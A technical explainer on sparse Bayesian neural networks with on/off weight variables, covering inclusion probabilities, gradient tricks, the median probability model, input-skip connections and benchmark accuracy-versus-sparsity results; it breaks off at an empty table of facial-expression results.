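Take a prior inclusion probability of $\psi = 0.01$ and a prior standard deviation of $\tau = 1$, and suppose the weight has a learned mean of 1 and a learned standard deviation of 0.1. If the weight is certainly present ($\alpha_k = 1$), the last term vanishes and the cost is

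$$\log\frac{1}{0.1} + \log\frac{1}{0.01} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.01 + 1}{2} = 2.303 + 4.605 - 0.5 + 0.505 = 6.91$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If the weight is certainly absent ($\alpha_k = 0$), only the last term remains, and the penalty is $\log(1/0.99) = 0.01$. Keeping the weight therefore improves the objective only if it raises the expected log-likelihood of the training data by more than the difference, 6.90 nats, which is equivalent to making the data about 1,000 times more probable. This improvement is a total over all training cases, so with 1,000 cases the weight must lower the average negative log-likelihood by 0.0069, and with 60,000 cases by only about 0.0001.

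Of the 6.90 nats, 4.60 come from the prior odds of 99 to 1. The other 2.31 come from narrowing the weight's value from the prior's range, about −2 to 2, to a small range around 1. This part is smaller for a less precise weight, falling to 0.82 nats with a learned standard deviation of 0.5. A larger weight increases it, and so does a wider slab, which spreads the prior over more values. With $\tau = 10$ it rises from 2.31 to 4.11 nats, so a wide prior can make the network sparser, even though it may look more permissive.

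The same formula shows where $\alpha_k$ ends up between 0 and 1. Let $G$ be the gain in expected log-likelihood from having the weight present instead of absent, and $C$ the price of its value (2.31 here). If everything else stays fixed, setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to $\alpha_k$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k} = \log\frac{\psi}{1-\psi} + G - C$$

In the example, a gain of 5 nats gives an inclusion probability of 0.13, 6.9 nats gives 0.50, 8 nats gives 0.75 and 12 nats gives 0.99. This gradual response is the main difference from L0 gates.

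A weight that can't affect the fit, such as one attached to a pixel that is black in every training image, has $G = 0$. Its optimal setting is to match the prior exactly, so its inclusion probability stays at $\psi$ rather than falling to zero. Such a weight disappears from the final network only because $\psi$ is below the cut-off, which is normally one half. An inclusion probability of 0.01 can therefore mean either that the data count against a weight or that they have no bearing on it.

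### Getting gradients past the switches

Training adjusts $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ by following gradients, but the on/off variables make this difficult. To draw $\gamma_k$, the computer picks a random number $\nu$ between 0 and 1 and switches the weight on if $\nu$ is below $\alpha_k$. Raising $\alpha_k$ from 0.600 to 0.601 almost never changes the result of a draw, so the slope of $\gamma_k$ with respect to $\alpha_k$ is zero nearly everywhere. In their first paper, Hubin and Storvik estimated the gradient by sampling on/off patterns and suggested a correction to make these noisy estimates more stable.

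Their 2023 paper replaces the switch with a dimmer. It uses the Concrete distribution, which *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced as a continuous stand-in for discrete random variables:

$$\tilde\gamma_k = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(\alpha_k) - \text{logit}(\nu)}{\delta}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The constant $\delta$ controls how sharp the switch is. With $\alpha_k = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a draw of $\nu = 0.5$ gives 0.98 and a draw of $\nu = 0.7$ gives 0.01, which are close to on and off. With $\delta = 1$, the same draws give 0.60 and 0.39. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the dimmer becomes a true switch again, but its slope vanishes for almost every draw, so $\delta$ has to be small enough to keep most values near on or off and large enough to leave a usable slope. Hard concrete gates use a variant of the same formula.

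One training step of this version goes as follows:

1. Take a random batch of $N$ of the $n$ training cases.
2. For every weight, draw a relaxed switch $\tilde\gamma_k$ and a value $w_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is standard normal noise.
3. Run the batch through the resulting network, and multiply its log-likelihood by $n/N$ so that it stands in for the whole training set.
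4. Subtract an estimate of the distance from the prior, and move the three numbers of every weight a little in the direction that raises the result.

After training, Hubin and Storvik set $\delta$ to zero and return to real switches.

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues avoid the relaxation altogether. Their method, the local reparametrization trick or LRT, skips the individual weights and draws each node's pre-activation, which is the sum that goes into the activation function. If $h$ is this sum, its mean and variance under $q$ are

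$$\mathbb{E}(h) = \mu_0 + \sum_k a_k\,\alpha_k\,\mu_k$$

$$\text{Var}(h) = \sigma_0^2 + \sum_k a_k^2\,\alpha_k\bigl(\sigma_k^2 + (1-\alpha_k)\mu_k^2\bigr)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ belong to the bias. The computer draws $h$ from a normal distribution with this mean and variance. Since $\alpha_k$ enters both formulas smoothly, the gradient passes through without any dimmer.

Consider a node with incoming values 2 and 1, weight means 0.5 and −3, both with standard deviation 0.1, inclusion probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and a bias of exactly 1. The node's mean is 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.3. The first weight adds 0.126 to the variance and the second adds 1.442, for a total of 1.57. Nearly all of the second weight's contribution comes from the term with $(1-\alpha_k)\mu_k^2$, which reflects uncertainty about whether the weight is included.

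This example also shows that the approximation can be weak when a node has few weights. With only two, the true distribution of $h$ isn't bell-shaped. 72% of it is close to 2, where the first weight is on and the second off, and another 18% is close to −1, where both are on. The central limit theorem justifies using a normal distribution, but it needs many independent terms, none of them dominant. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues acknowledge this condition and report that the two ways of sampling gave approximately the same distribution in their checks. In a very sparse network, a node may depend on a few large weights, and then the approximation is good only if their inclusion probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

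The LRT makes training faster because it needs fewer random numbers. The layer connecting 784 pixels to 400 hidden nodes has 313,600 weights, so the relaxed version needs 627,200 random numbers for it at every step. The LRT needs one for each hidden node and image, or 40,000 for a batch of 100 images. One pass through the training data took Skaaret-Lund and colleagues about 4 seconds with the LRT and 13 seconds with the original method.

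### What independence leaves out, and what flows add

Treating the weights as independent can distort the inclusion probabilities. In the two-weight table, the data favor having one of the weights but not both, which an independent approximation can't express. Even with the correct inclusion probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, it would put the chance that both are present at 0.27, when it is really 0.10. The independent distribution that minimizes the KL divergence has inclusion probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.32, so it exaggerates the preference for the first weight.

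Hubin and Storvik themselves call the independent version a rather crude approximation that can mislead. Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, keep the on/off variables independent but improve the objective by averaging over many weighted samples. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the learned inclusion probabilities approach the exact ones as the number of samples grows. However, their method is for linear regression, where one can integrate out the weight values exactly. In networks the error can be considerable. On a housing dataset, with a prior inclusion probability of 0.3, Arnstad and colleagues found that an LBBNN set 86–88% of weights to zero, compared with 64–69% for their samplers.

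For weights that lead into hidden nodes, though, exact inclusion probabilities wouldn't be much use for drawing a network. Hidden nodes in the same layer are interchangeable, because swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves every prediction unchanged. If the prior treats the nodes alike, an input's connections to them must all have the same exact inclusion probability. Suppose only one connection is needed from input 1 to a layer of 20 nodes to fit the data. Each of the 20 possible connections would then have an exact inclusion probability of roughly one in 20, and removing those below one half would delete them all. The variational approximation usually settles on one arrangement, which may depend on the starting values, and gives the chosen connection a probability near 1. A high inclusion probability inside a network therefore applies to one arrangement of the nodes.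 Direct connections from an input to the output, which Høyheim and colleagues add in ISLaB, don't have this ambiguity.

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues bring back some of the missing dependence with normalizing flows. A flow starts with simple random numbers and passes them through a series of reversible transformations, which can produce complicated joint distributions whose density is still easy to calculate. In the FLOW variant of the LBBNN, the flow produces one random multiplier $z_i$ for each node $i$ in a layer, and the weights leaving that node have mean $z_i\mu_k$ instead of $\mu_k$. Each step of the flow mixes the previous multipliers with new values:

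$$z^{(t)} = \kappa^{(t)} \odot z^{(t-1)} + \bigl(1-\kappa^{(t)}\bigr) \odot m^{(t)}$$

A small neural network computes $\kappa^{(t)}$ (between 0 and 1) and $m^{(t)}$. For each node, it uses only the multipliers of earlier nodes in the list, so the log density changes by $-\sum_i \log\kappa_i^{(t)}$.

Suppose two inputs are copies of each other, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, say 2. If the weights have independent distributions, both must stay close to fixed values, such as 1 and 1, or the sum would vary. With a flow, the multipliers can move in opposite directions, (1.5, 0.5) in one draw and (0.4, 1.6) in the next, which keeps the sum at 2 while showing how uncertain each weight is.

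The on/off variables remain independent even in the FLOW variant. It can imitate "one or the other" by bringing a multiplier close to zero, but it doesn't model that choice in the inclusion probabilities. Hubin and Storvik tried to in 2023 by letting the inclusion probabilities within a layer vary together according to a multivariate normal distribution. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues left this option out of their comparison because it had not improved the results.

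Flows also make training slower. The distance from the prior no longer has an exact formula because it requires averaging over all values of the multipliers. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues therefore use a second flow to bound it. The bound is looser than the original, and a pass through the data takes 17 seconds instead of 4. But the sparse networks were better. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, the FLOW variant had a median accuracy of 91.1% with 9.6% of its weights, compared with 90.3% and 13.6% for the LRT variant.

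### Bayesian methods without on/off probabilities

The horseshoe prior multiplies weights by random scales instead of switching them on or off. In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017), weight $j$ of node $i$ is $w_{ij} = \tilde{w}_{ij}\,\tilde{z}_i\,s$, where $\tilde{w}_{ij}$ is standard normal. The global scale $s$ pulls the whole layer toward zero. The local scale $\tilde{z}_i$ follows a half-Cauchy distribution, which is above 10 in about 6% of draws and below 0.1 in another 6%, so a few nodes can keep large weights while others shrink almost to zero. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017) independently proposed much the same method, and *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (2018) refined it by limiting the largest weights and keeping more of the dependence in the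 posterior. Because everything is continuous, gradients work without special tricks, but no weight is ever exactly zero. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold for removal, which Arnstad and colleagues say can be difficult.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen nodes at each step to prevent overfitting. Variational dropout instead multiplies each weight by normally distributed noise and learns how much noise the weight can tolerate. Its "dropout rate" is the ratio of variance to squared mean, $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. A weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3 has a rate of 9, which suggests that it is mostly noise and can be pruned. The rate can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Louizos and colleagues extended the method to whole nodes but still prune with a threshold. A more serious problem is that the prior is proportional to $1/|w|$ and has an infinite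 total area. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues point out that this can make the posterior invalid too, in which case the results have no Bayesian interpretation. *Neural Feature Governance* adds that there is no principled way to convert dropout rates into inclusion probabilities for neurons.

Concrete dropout also learns a probability, but it is the probability of dropping a node rather than of including a weight. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) used the same relaxation as Hubin and Storvik to learn one drop probability for each layer. They wanted good uncertainty estimates, and their drop probability reflects the remaining uncertainty about the function being learned. On noisy data from a straight line, it was near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. In theory it falls to zero as the data accumulate, so nothing is dropped, whereas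 the inclusion probability of an unneeded weight should stay low. Hubin and Storvik note that because all connections in a layer share one probability, a cutoff of one half would either keep or delete the whole layer.

Laplace-SpaM, the method of Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, makes a network easier to prune before anyone prunes it. It gives each weight its own normal prior, centered on zero, and learns how tight each prior should be. The guide is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all weight values that the priors allow. Tightening the prior on a weight that the data don't need raises the marginal likelihood, and the tighter prior in turn pulls the weight toward zero. To make the calculation feasible, Dhahri and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights.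 They then score each weight as

$$S_k = P_{kk}\,\theta_k^2$$

where $\theta_k$ is the trained value and $P_{kk}$ the posterior precision, which is one over the variance if one ignores dependence between weights. The score is then the squared number of standard deviations between the weight and zero. A weight of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1, and a weight of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.25, so the second goes first.

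The approach works well for compression. An image classifier had an accuracy of 90.0% after 95% of its weights were removed, with no further training, compared with 32.9% for ordinary training followed by magnitude pruning. Most of the improvement came from the training rather than the score, since magnitude pruning after the same training reached 81.8%. The score only ranks the weights, so the user still decides how many to delete. The Laplace approximation also describes the posterior only around a single solution, as Dhahri and colleagues acknowledge, so the score can't show whether a quite different set of weights would explain the data equally well.

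## How do inclusion probabilities become a network that can be drawn?

A trained LBBNN has an inclusion probability for every weight, but a diagram must either show a weight or omit it. Høyheim and colleagues draw the median probability model, which keeps the weights whose inclusion probability is above one half. They then remove any remaining weight that isn't on a path from an input to the output.

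### Why one half?

The rule comes from linear regression, where averaging over all structures gives the best predictions, but practical constraints sometimes force people to choose a single structure and use it repeatedly. In *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, every optimality theorem that Barbieri and Berger (2004) could prove was about the median probability model. This surprised them, because they had been looking for conditions under which the most probable structure is the best choice, as statisticians commonly assumed it was.

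Suppose an input has a coefficient of 2 whenever it is included, and its inclusion probability is 0.6. Its average coefficient over structures is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A single structure must use either 2, which is off from the average by 0.8, or 0, which is off by 1.2, so keeping the input is better. If the inclusion probability is 0.4, the average is 0.8 and dropping the input is better. The two errors are equal when the probability is 0.5.

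With several inputs, the expected squared error of a single structure exceeds that of the average by

$$R = \sum_i \tilde\beta_i^2\, q_i\,(l_i - p_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the inclusion probability of input $i$, $\tilde\beta_i$ is its estimated coefficient, $q_i$ is the average square of its value in future cases, and $l_i$ is 1 if the structure contains the input and 0 if it doesn't. Each term involves only one input, so one can minimize the sum by choosing each $l_i$ separately, and the best choice is always whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to $p_i$.

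The formula holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated, each input's estimated coefficient stays the same whichever other inputs are present, and the structure the rule picks is among those under consideration. Barbieri and Berger proved a similar result for correlated inputs when the candidate structures form a fixed sequence, each containing the previous one. The rule then adds up the structures' probabilities from the smallest structure upward and stops when the total reaches one half, which explains the word "median". *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) extended the result for uncorrelated inputs to any prior that treats the coefficients as independent, including the usual spike-and-slab priors.

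These theorems are about prediction, and they assume that the analyst's posterior is correct. They don't show that the inputs with inclusion probabilities above one half generated the data, or even that the chosen structure is the most probable one. In a well-known dataset with 13 observations and four inputs, Barbieri and Berger found that the most probable structure contained inputs 1 and 2, with probability 0.28. The inclusion probabilities of the four inputs were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55, so the median probability model contained inputs 1, 2 and 4, a structure with a probability of only 0.19. The median probability model had an excess error of 0.18, the lowest of all 16 structures, compared with 8.19 for the most probable one. The inputs in this dataset are highly correlated, so the theorem didn't guarantee this result.

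### Three copies of one input

The rule can also fail badly. In an example that Barbieri and Berger credit to Merlise Clyde, three inputs are nearly identical and any one of them predicts the outcome almost perfectly. Every candidate structure contains either one input or none. Given the data, the empty structure has almost no probability and the other three are about equally probable, so each input has an inclusion probability of about one third. The median probability model then drops all three and predicts the same value for every case, although one of them almost certainly belongs in the model.

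If a structure may contain several copies, the result depends on the prior. Barbieri and colleagues show that under the g-prior, a common choice in regression, a second or third copy leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Suppose each of the three copies has a prior inclusion probability of $\psi$, and the data require at least one of them. Each copy then has an inclusion probability of

$$\frac{\psi}{1-(1-\psi)^3}$$

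With $\psi = 0.01$, each copy's inclusion probability is 0.34, and the rule drops every copy. With $\psi = 0.5$, it is 0.57, and the rule keeps them all. The switch occurs at about $\psi = 0.38$. If there were only two copies, the rule would always keep both, because the same calculation gives each an inclusion probability of $1/(2-\psi)$, which is more than one half.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that identical copies of an input should be judged by the joint probability that at least one is present. When the other inputs are uncorrelated, the best single structure contains a copy if this probability is above one half, and the predictions are the same whichever copy it contains and however many. The median probability model goes wrong only when it drops every copy in a group whose joint probability is above one half. The loss may be small if the input is merely helpful, but the predictions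 will be very poor if it is crucial.

The joint probability has a weakness too, because it starts higher for an input with many copies. With $\psi = 0.01$, the prior probability that at least one of ten copies is present is 9.6%, compared with 1% for an input without copies. Giving each copy a lower prior inclusion probability can correct for this, but it makes the median rule even more likely to drop them all.

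Ordinary correlation is much less of a problem. Barbieri and colleagues examined regressions with 10 to 100 observations and two inputs, whose correlation ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. The median probability model was the best single structure in 84% to 92% of cases, depending on how many inputs had a real effect. When it wasn't the best, it was nearly always too small. But two inputs can't reproduce the problem with three copies, and with three inputs they found counterexamples to each rule they had proved for two.

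### From inputs to weights

All of these results concern linear models. Høyheim and colleagues apply the same cutoff to every weight in a network, where the proof doesn't hold. The best value of one weight depends on which others are present, and the weights along a path multiply each other's effects. Suppose an input reaches the output through a path of three weights, each with an independent inclusion probability of 0.6. The whole path is present in only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of draws from the full model, but the median probability model always includes it. The cutoff is therefore a heuristic in networks, and people who use it should compare the sparse model's predictions with those of the full model.

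Copies may also behave differently in an LBBNN, because the variational approximation tends to settle on one arrangement. It could give an arbitrary copy an inclusion probability near 1 and the others near 0, and the network would then keep the information it needs.

### Letting inputs skip layers

In an ordinary LBBNN, an input can reach the output only by passing through every hidden layer. If the outcome is just the sum of two inputs, even a very sparse diagram will show them going through a series of nonlinear functions. Høyheim and colleagues avoid this with input-skip, which appends the inputs to the values of every hidden layer so that nodes in the next layer can use them directly. Without the layer indices, the value of a node in any layer after the first hidden one is

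$$a = o\left(w_0 + \sum_k \gamma_k\, a_k\, w_k + \sum_i \gamma'_i\, x_i\, w'_i\right)$$

The second sum is new, and its primes mark the direct connections from the inputs $x_i$. Each direct connection has its own on/off variable, so the network can learn how many layers to use. If only connections from inputs to the output survive, the result is a linear regression, or a logistic regression when there are two classes. If no input is connected to the output, the prediction is a constant. Otherwise some inputs pass through one or more hidden layers. Unlike in LassoNet, in ISLaB an input can connect to the hidden layers even if its direct weight to the output is zero.

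Input-skip makes the network larger during training. The number of extra weights is the number of inputs times the number of nodes after the first hidden layer:

| Network | Weights without input-skip | Extra weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data: 4 inputs, four hidden layers of 20, 1 output | 1,300 | 244 | 19% |
| Handwritten digits: 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600, 10 outputs | 836,400 | 478,240 | 57% |
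| Facial expressions: 2,304 inputs, two hidden layers of 200, 3 outputs | 501,400 | 467,712 | 93% |

The increase is greatest with many inputs and small hidden layers. The digit network with input-skip has three learned numbers per weight, about 3.9 million in total, not counting biases.

The starting values helped ISLaB reach its two-weight solution to the simulated problem with a sum of two inputs. Høyheim and colleagues began training with inclusion probabilities of about 0.993 for connections from inputs and below 0.001 for connections from hidden nodes, so the network was close to linear from the start. They used similar starting values for a breast cancer dataset, and the result was also linear. The mouse protein data provide better evidence that training can discard hidden layers, because every connection began with an inclusion probability above 0.9999 and the final network was still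 linear.

### Active paths and depth

Some of the weights that survive the cut may have no role in linking inputs to the output. Consider a network with three inputs, three hidden nodes in one layer, and an output $y$, in which five weights remain:

| Surviving weight | Active? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | No | $h_1$ has no connection to the output |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | Yes | $x_2$ reaches the output through $h_2$ |
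| $h_2 \to y$ | Yes | It completes the path from $x_2$ |
| $x_3 \to y$ | Yes | $x_3$ reaches the output directly |
| $h_3 \to y$ | No | No input reaches $h_3$ |

Høyheim and colleagues define an active path as a chain of adjacent weights that connects an input to an output, either directly or through hidden nodes. Three of the five weights here are on an active path. In a larger network, one can find the active weights by working forward from the inputs to mark every node they reach, then backward from the outputs to mark every node that leads to one. A weight is active if its starting node has the first mark and its end node has the second.

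Removing $x_1 \to h_1$ changes no predictions, but removing $h_3 \to y$ might. Although $h_3$ receives no input, it still has a bias and can output a constant. If that constant is 0.5 and the weight is 2, the node adds 1 to the sum at $y$ in every case. Høyheim and colleagues leave such paths out because they are mainly interested in the inputs, and because a single bias can add the same amount. Deleting the weight from the model as well as the drawing shifts every prediction unless the bias of $y$ is increased by that 1.

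The contribution depth of an input is the number of weights between where it enters the network and the output. It is 2 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$, so this network has a maximum depth of 2 and an average depth of 1.5. With input-skip, the same input can enter at several layers and so have several depths. In a network with four hidden layers, an input that enters at the first layer has a depth of 5, while one that goes straight to the output has a depth of 1. If there are no active paths, the maximum and average are both zero.

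The published average depths appear to count every active weight that leaves an input, although Høyheim and colleagues' formula takes a union of sets, which would strictly count each depth only once. Their L1 network for the linear problem typically had an average depth of 1.7 and a maximum of 2. Counting depths 1 and 2 once each would give an average of 1.5.

A depth of 1 means an input has a linear effect on the sum at the output. A greater depth means the input passes through at least one activation function, although its effect may still be nearly linear, since the sigmoid in these hidden nodes is almost straight around zero. On the simulated problem with curved relationships and uncorrelated inputs, the maximum depth was typically 3 for the LRT variant of ISLaB and 4 for the FLOW variant, out of a possible 5. On the handwritten digits, the average depths were 1.9 for LRT and 1.7 for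 FLOW, so many connections from pixels went directly to the output.

### Why did the reported density fall so far?

For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Høyheim and colleagues compare a density of about 10% for an earlier LBBNN with about 0.09% for the LRT variant of ISLaB. That variant typically had 1,158 active weights out of 1,314,640. They attribute the drop partly to input-skip, which lets active paths form close to the output and can make earlier layers unnecessary. The other reason they give is that they count only active weights, whereas the earlier figure included every weight above the cutoff. They acknowledge that the lower density doesn't necessarily reflect a noteworthy difference between the methods.

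They don't estimate how much each change contributed, but a rough calculation suggests that counting alone wouldn't explain a hundredfold fall if the remaining weights were spread evenly. If the digit network without input-skip kept a random 10% of its weights, nearly every node in the first hidden layer would still have connections on both sides. A node in the second hidden layer has only 10 possible connections to the outputs and would lose all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. The weights leading into those nodes would be inactive, but they would make up only about 15% of the remaining weights, so the density would fall from 10% to 8.5%. Counting could matter much more in a trained network if the remaining weights cluster around nodes with no path to the outputs.

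The earlier LBBNN paper also used a higher prior inclusion probability for its image classifiers (0.10) than Høyheim and colleagues used for the digits (0.01). With the lower prior alone, a weight must improve the fit by 2.4 nats more to be kept, so some of the extra sparsity probably comes from the prior.

Input-skip also increases the total number of weights used to calculate density. Dividing the 1,158 active weights by the 836,400 weights in the same network without input-skip gives a density of 0.14% instead of 0.09%. This difference is small compared with the fall from 10%, but it shows why the number of active weights is better than a percentage for comparing networks with different layouts.

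### What a user gets

*LBBNN* (Skaaret-Lund, Hubin and Høyheim, 2026) is a package for the statistical language R that provides these models, including input-skip. Its worked example on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, sorts raisins into two classes using seven measurements. The network has two hidden layers of five nodes each, giving 107 weights with input-skip. The prior inclusion probability is 0.5. Training took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor.

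The median probability model kept 14 weights, a density of 13.1%. Of these, 11 were active, which lowers the density to 10.3%. The sparse model classified 160 of 180 test raisins correctly and the full model 156, too small a difference to show that either is better. The package draws the sparse network as a graph, in which only four of the seven inputs appear. It also prints a summary with the number of connections kept from each input and the input's average inclusion probability:

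| Input | Kept into first hidden layer | Kept into second hidden layer | Kept into output | Average inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.195 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.406 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| x5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| x6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.287 |

Inputs x3 and x6 each have two connections to the output, one direct (depth 1) and one through both hidden layers (depth 3). Input x2 has only one, with a depth of 2.

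The last column shows the average inclusion probability over an input's 11 possible connections, five into each hidden layer and one into the output. This is not the probability that the network uses the input. Input x5 has a slightly higher average than x2, but the drawing includes x2 and omits x5 because one of x2's connections has a probability above one half, while x5's probability is spread over several connections that are all below it.

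The full model still uses x5's connections in some draws. Their average inclusion probability of 0.198 over 11 connections means about two are present in a typical draw. Since the approximation treats the on/off variables as independent, the averages for each layer imply that at least one is present in more than 91% of draws. Some of these connections may not reach the output or may have tiny weights, and the sparse model evidently predicts well without them. But x5's absence from the drawing shows only that no single connection passed the cutoff, much as happened with the three copies in regression.

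Høyheim and colleagues warn that drawings like this may be less useful for deeper and more complex models. For the digit images, where ISLaB keeps about 900 to 1,200 active weights, they show maps of the pixels used at each layer instead of a graph.

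## How much accuracy is lost as the network gets sparser?

The measured loss depends on which model the sparse one is compared with. Comparing it with the full model it came from measures only the accuracy lost in the final pruning, while comparing it with the best dense model for the same data also includes any accuracy the method lost during training. For example, on a set of face photographs, reducing an ISLaB network to 24 weights lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but the reduced network was about 17 points less accurate than the best model in the same study.

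Høyheim and colleagues trained each model ten times on each of six real datasets, with different random seeds, and reported the median, lowest and highest results. They didn't include an ordinary network trained without a penalty, a prior or dropout, so the best full model in their study must serve as the dense baseline.

### Handwritten digits

The MNIST collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ISLaB started with 1,314,640 weights. The table gives medians, with the range over the ten runs in parentheses. For the L1 network, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

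| Model | Weights used | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 593 (581–604) | 92.0% | 91.9% (91.9–92.2) |
| ISLaB, FLOW | 887 (824–935) | 96.7% | 96.7% (96.5–97.0) |
| ISLaB, LRT | 1,158 (1,112–1,258) | 96.8% | 96.5% (96.4–96.8) |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 1$ | 1,093 (1,076–1,106) | 90.6% | 90.6% (90.5–90.6) |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1,840 (1,808–1,853) | 92.3% | 92.2% (92.1–92.2) |
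| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2,196 (2,169–2,701) | 92.7% | 92.4% (92.2–93.9) |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 12,276 (10,968–13,023) | 98.3% | 98.4% (98.2–98.4) |
| Laplace-SpaM | 22,608 (no variation) | 98.1% | 98.0% (98.0–98.1) |
| Horseshoe network | 29,342 (28,188–30,407) | 98.3% | 98.0% (97.9–98.1) |

The final pruning step lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 points for any method in the table, even though ISLaB's FLOW variant kept only about one weight in 1,500. ISLaB is 1.7 points behind the best models, which means about 330 wrong answers on the test images instead of 160. The best full models, both at 98.4%, were a network with concrete dropout and a version of ISLaB with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

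ISLaB's FLOW variant uses about 300 more weights than the linear model and makes well under half as many errors. The network with the weakest L1 penalty halves the errors again, but uses another 11,000 weights. At least for these methods, the first few hundred weights beyond a linear model reduce errors far more than the thousands that follow.

According to the abstract, ISLaB reached 97% accuracy with 935 weights. For the FLOW variant, 97.0% was the highest sparse accuracy in ten runs, and 935 was the largest number of weights. The published table doesn't show whether both came from the same run. The medians, 96.7% and 887 weights, are a better guide to typical results. To illustrate local explanations, Høyheim and colleagues trained a separate LRT network with ReLU activations instead of sigmoids. It used 1,115 weights and had an accuracy of 95.5%.

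The L1 results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ every run ended as a linear model, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ most did. Only the weakest penalty reliably left the hidden layers in use. With the strongest penalty, the network used almost twice as many weights as the linear Bayesian model and was still less accurate, probably because the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Retraining those weights without the penalty might have improved accuracy.

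The sweep also has no results between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Over that gap, the number of weights rises from about 2,200 to 12,300 and accuracy rises from 92.4% to 98.4%. The sweep therefore can't show how many weights an L1 network would need to match ISLaB's 96.7%, and 4,000 and 11,000 are both plausible.

The comparison with Laplace-SpaM also needs care. The user decides how much it prunes, so it kept the same number of weights every time. That number equals all 6,000 weights in the last layer, which Høyheim and colleagues left unpruned, plus 2% of the rest. A harsher setting might have given a much smaller network with similar accuracy. They also compare ISLaB with a lottery ticket network of about 1,300 weights and 95% accuracy. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) describes a closer competitor, which trains by random changes instead of gradients and sets weights to zero whenever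 doing so doesn't raise the loss. It cut a digit recognition network from 334,336 weights to about 1,097 with more than 95.5% accuracy, but this seems to have been measured on the training images, where accuracy is usually higher than on new ones.

### When a nearly linear model is enough

Sparser networks lose little or no accuracy on three datasets of measured variables. The tasks are to tell malignant from benign breast tumors, to use protein levels to sort mice into eight groups defined by genotype, training and drug treatment, and to predict the number of rings in an abalone's shell, which indicates its age. The table gives the median result for each sparse model, with the median number of weights in parentheses. Abalone results are root mean squared errors, roughly the typical error in rings, so lower is better.

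| Sparse model | Breast cancer, accuracy | Mice proteins, accuracy | Abalone, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISLaB, LRT | 96.5% (4) | 99.1% (140) | 2.08 (24.5) |
| ISLaB, FLOW | 96.5% (4.5) | 97.2% (98.5) | 2.12 (11) |
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 98.2% (5) | 96.8% (63) | 2.24 (9) |
| Linear Bayesian model, FLOW | 98.2% (5) | 96.3% (103) | 2.19 (7) |
| L1 network | 98.2% (9.5) | 99.1% (214.5) | 2.08 (95) |
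| Horseshoe network | 93.0% (7) | 99.1% (542.5) | 2.06 (141.5) |
| Laplace-SpaM | 93.0% (140) | 94.0% (1,931) | 2.12 (2,290) |

The breast cancer test set has only 57 cases, so 96.5% means 55 correct answers and 98.2% means 56, a difference too small to justify choosing one method over another. The table shows that networks with four or five of their initial 5,580 weights can do about as well as anything else in the study. Every ISLaB and L1 network for this problem was linear. Høyheim and colleagues report that two other Bayesian methods, both able to include nonlinear terms, had also selected only linear ones.

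On the mouse data, with 108 test cases, ISLaB's LRT variant typically made one mistake and the FLOW variant three. Both were linear in all ten runs, so hidden layers can't explain why the LRT variant did better than the model that was linear from the start. The LRT variant kept more than twice as many weights as that model and trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 500, and either difference could be the reason. Laplace-SpaM's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.0% after its final cut, the largest such loss on the three datasets, even though it kept far more weights than ISLaB.

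Some nonlinearity does improve predictions on the abalone data. ISLaB's LRT variant had an error of 2.08 rings, about 7% lower than the matching linear model's 2.24. It used 24.5 of its 43,809 weights, and no full model in the study had a median error below 2.06. The FLOW variant was sparser but less consistent, with errors from 2.07 to 2.21 across the ten runs.

Removing weights during training loses little accuracy in these cases because a few measured variables, combined in a simple way, carry most of the available information.

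### When sparsity costs more

Høyheim and colleagues tested a harder task, classifying facial expressions, on 48-by-48-pixel photographs of happy, surprised and neutral faces from the FER2013 collection. They used 17,270 photographs for training and 1,919 for testing.

| Model | Weights used | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
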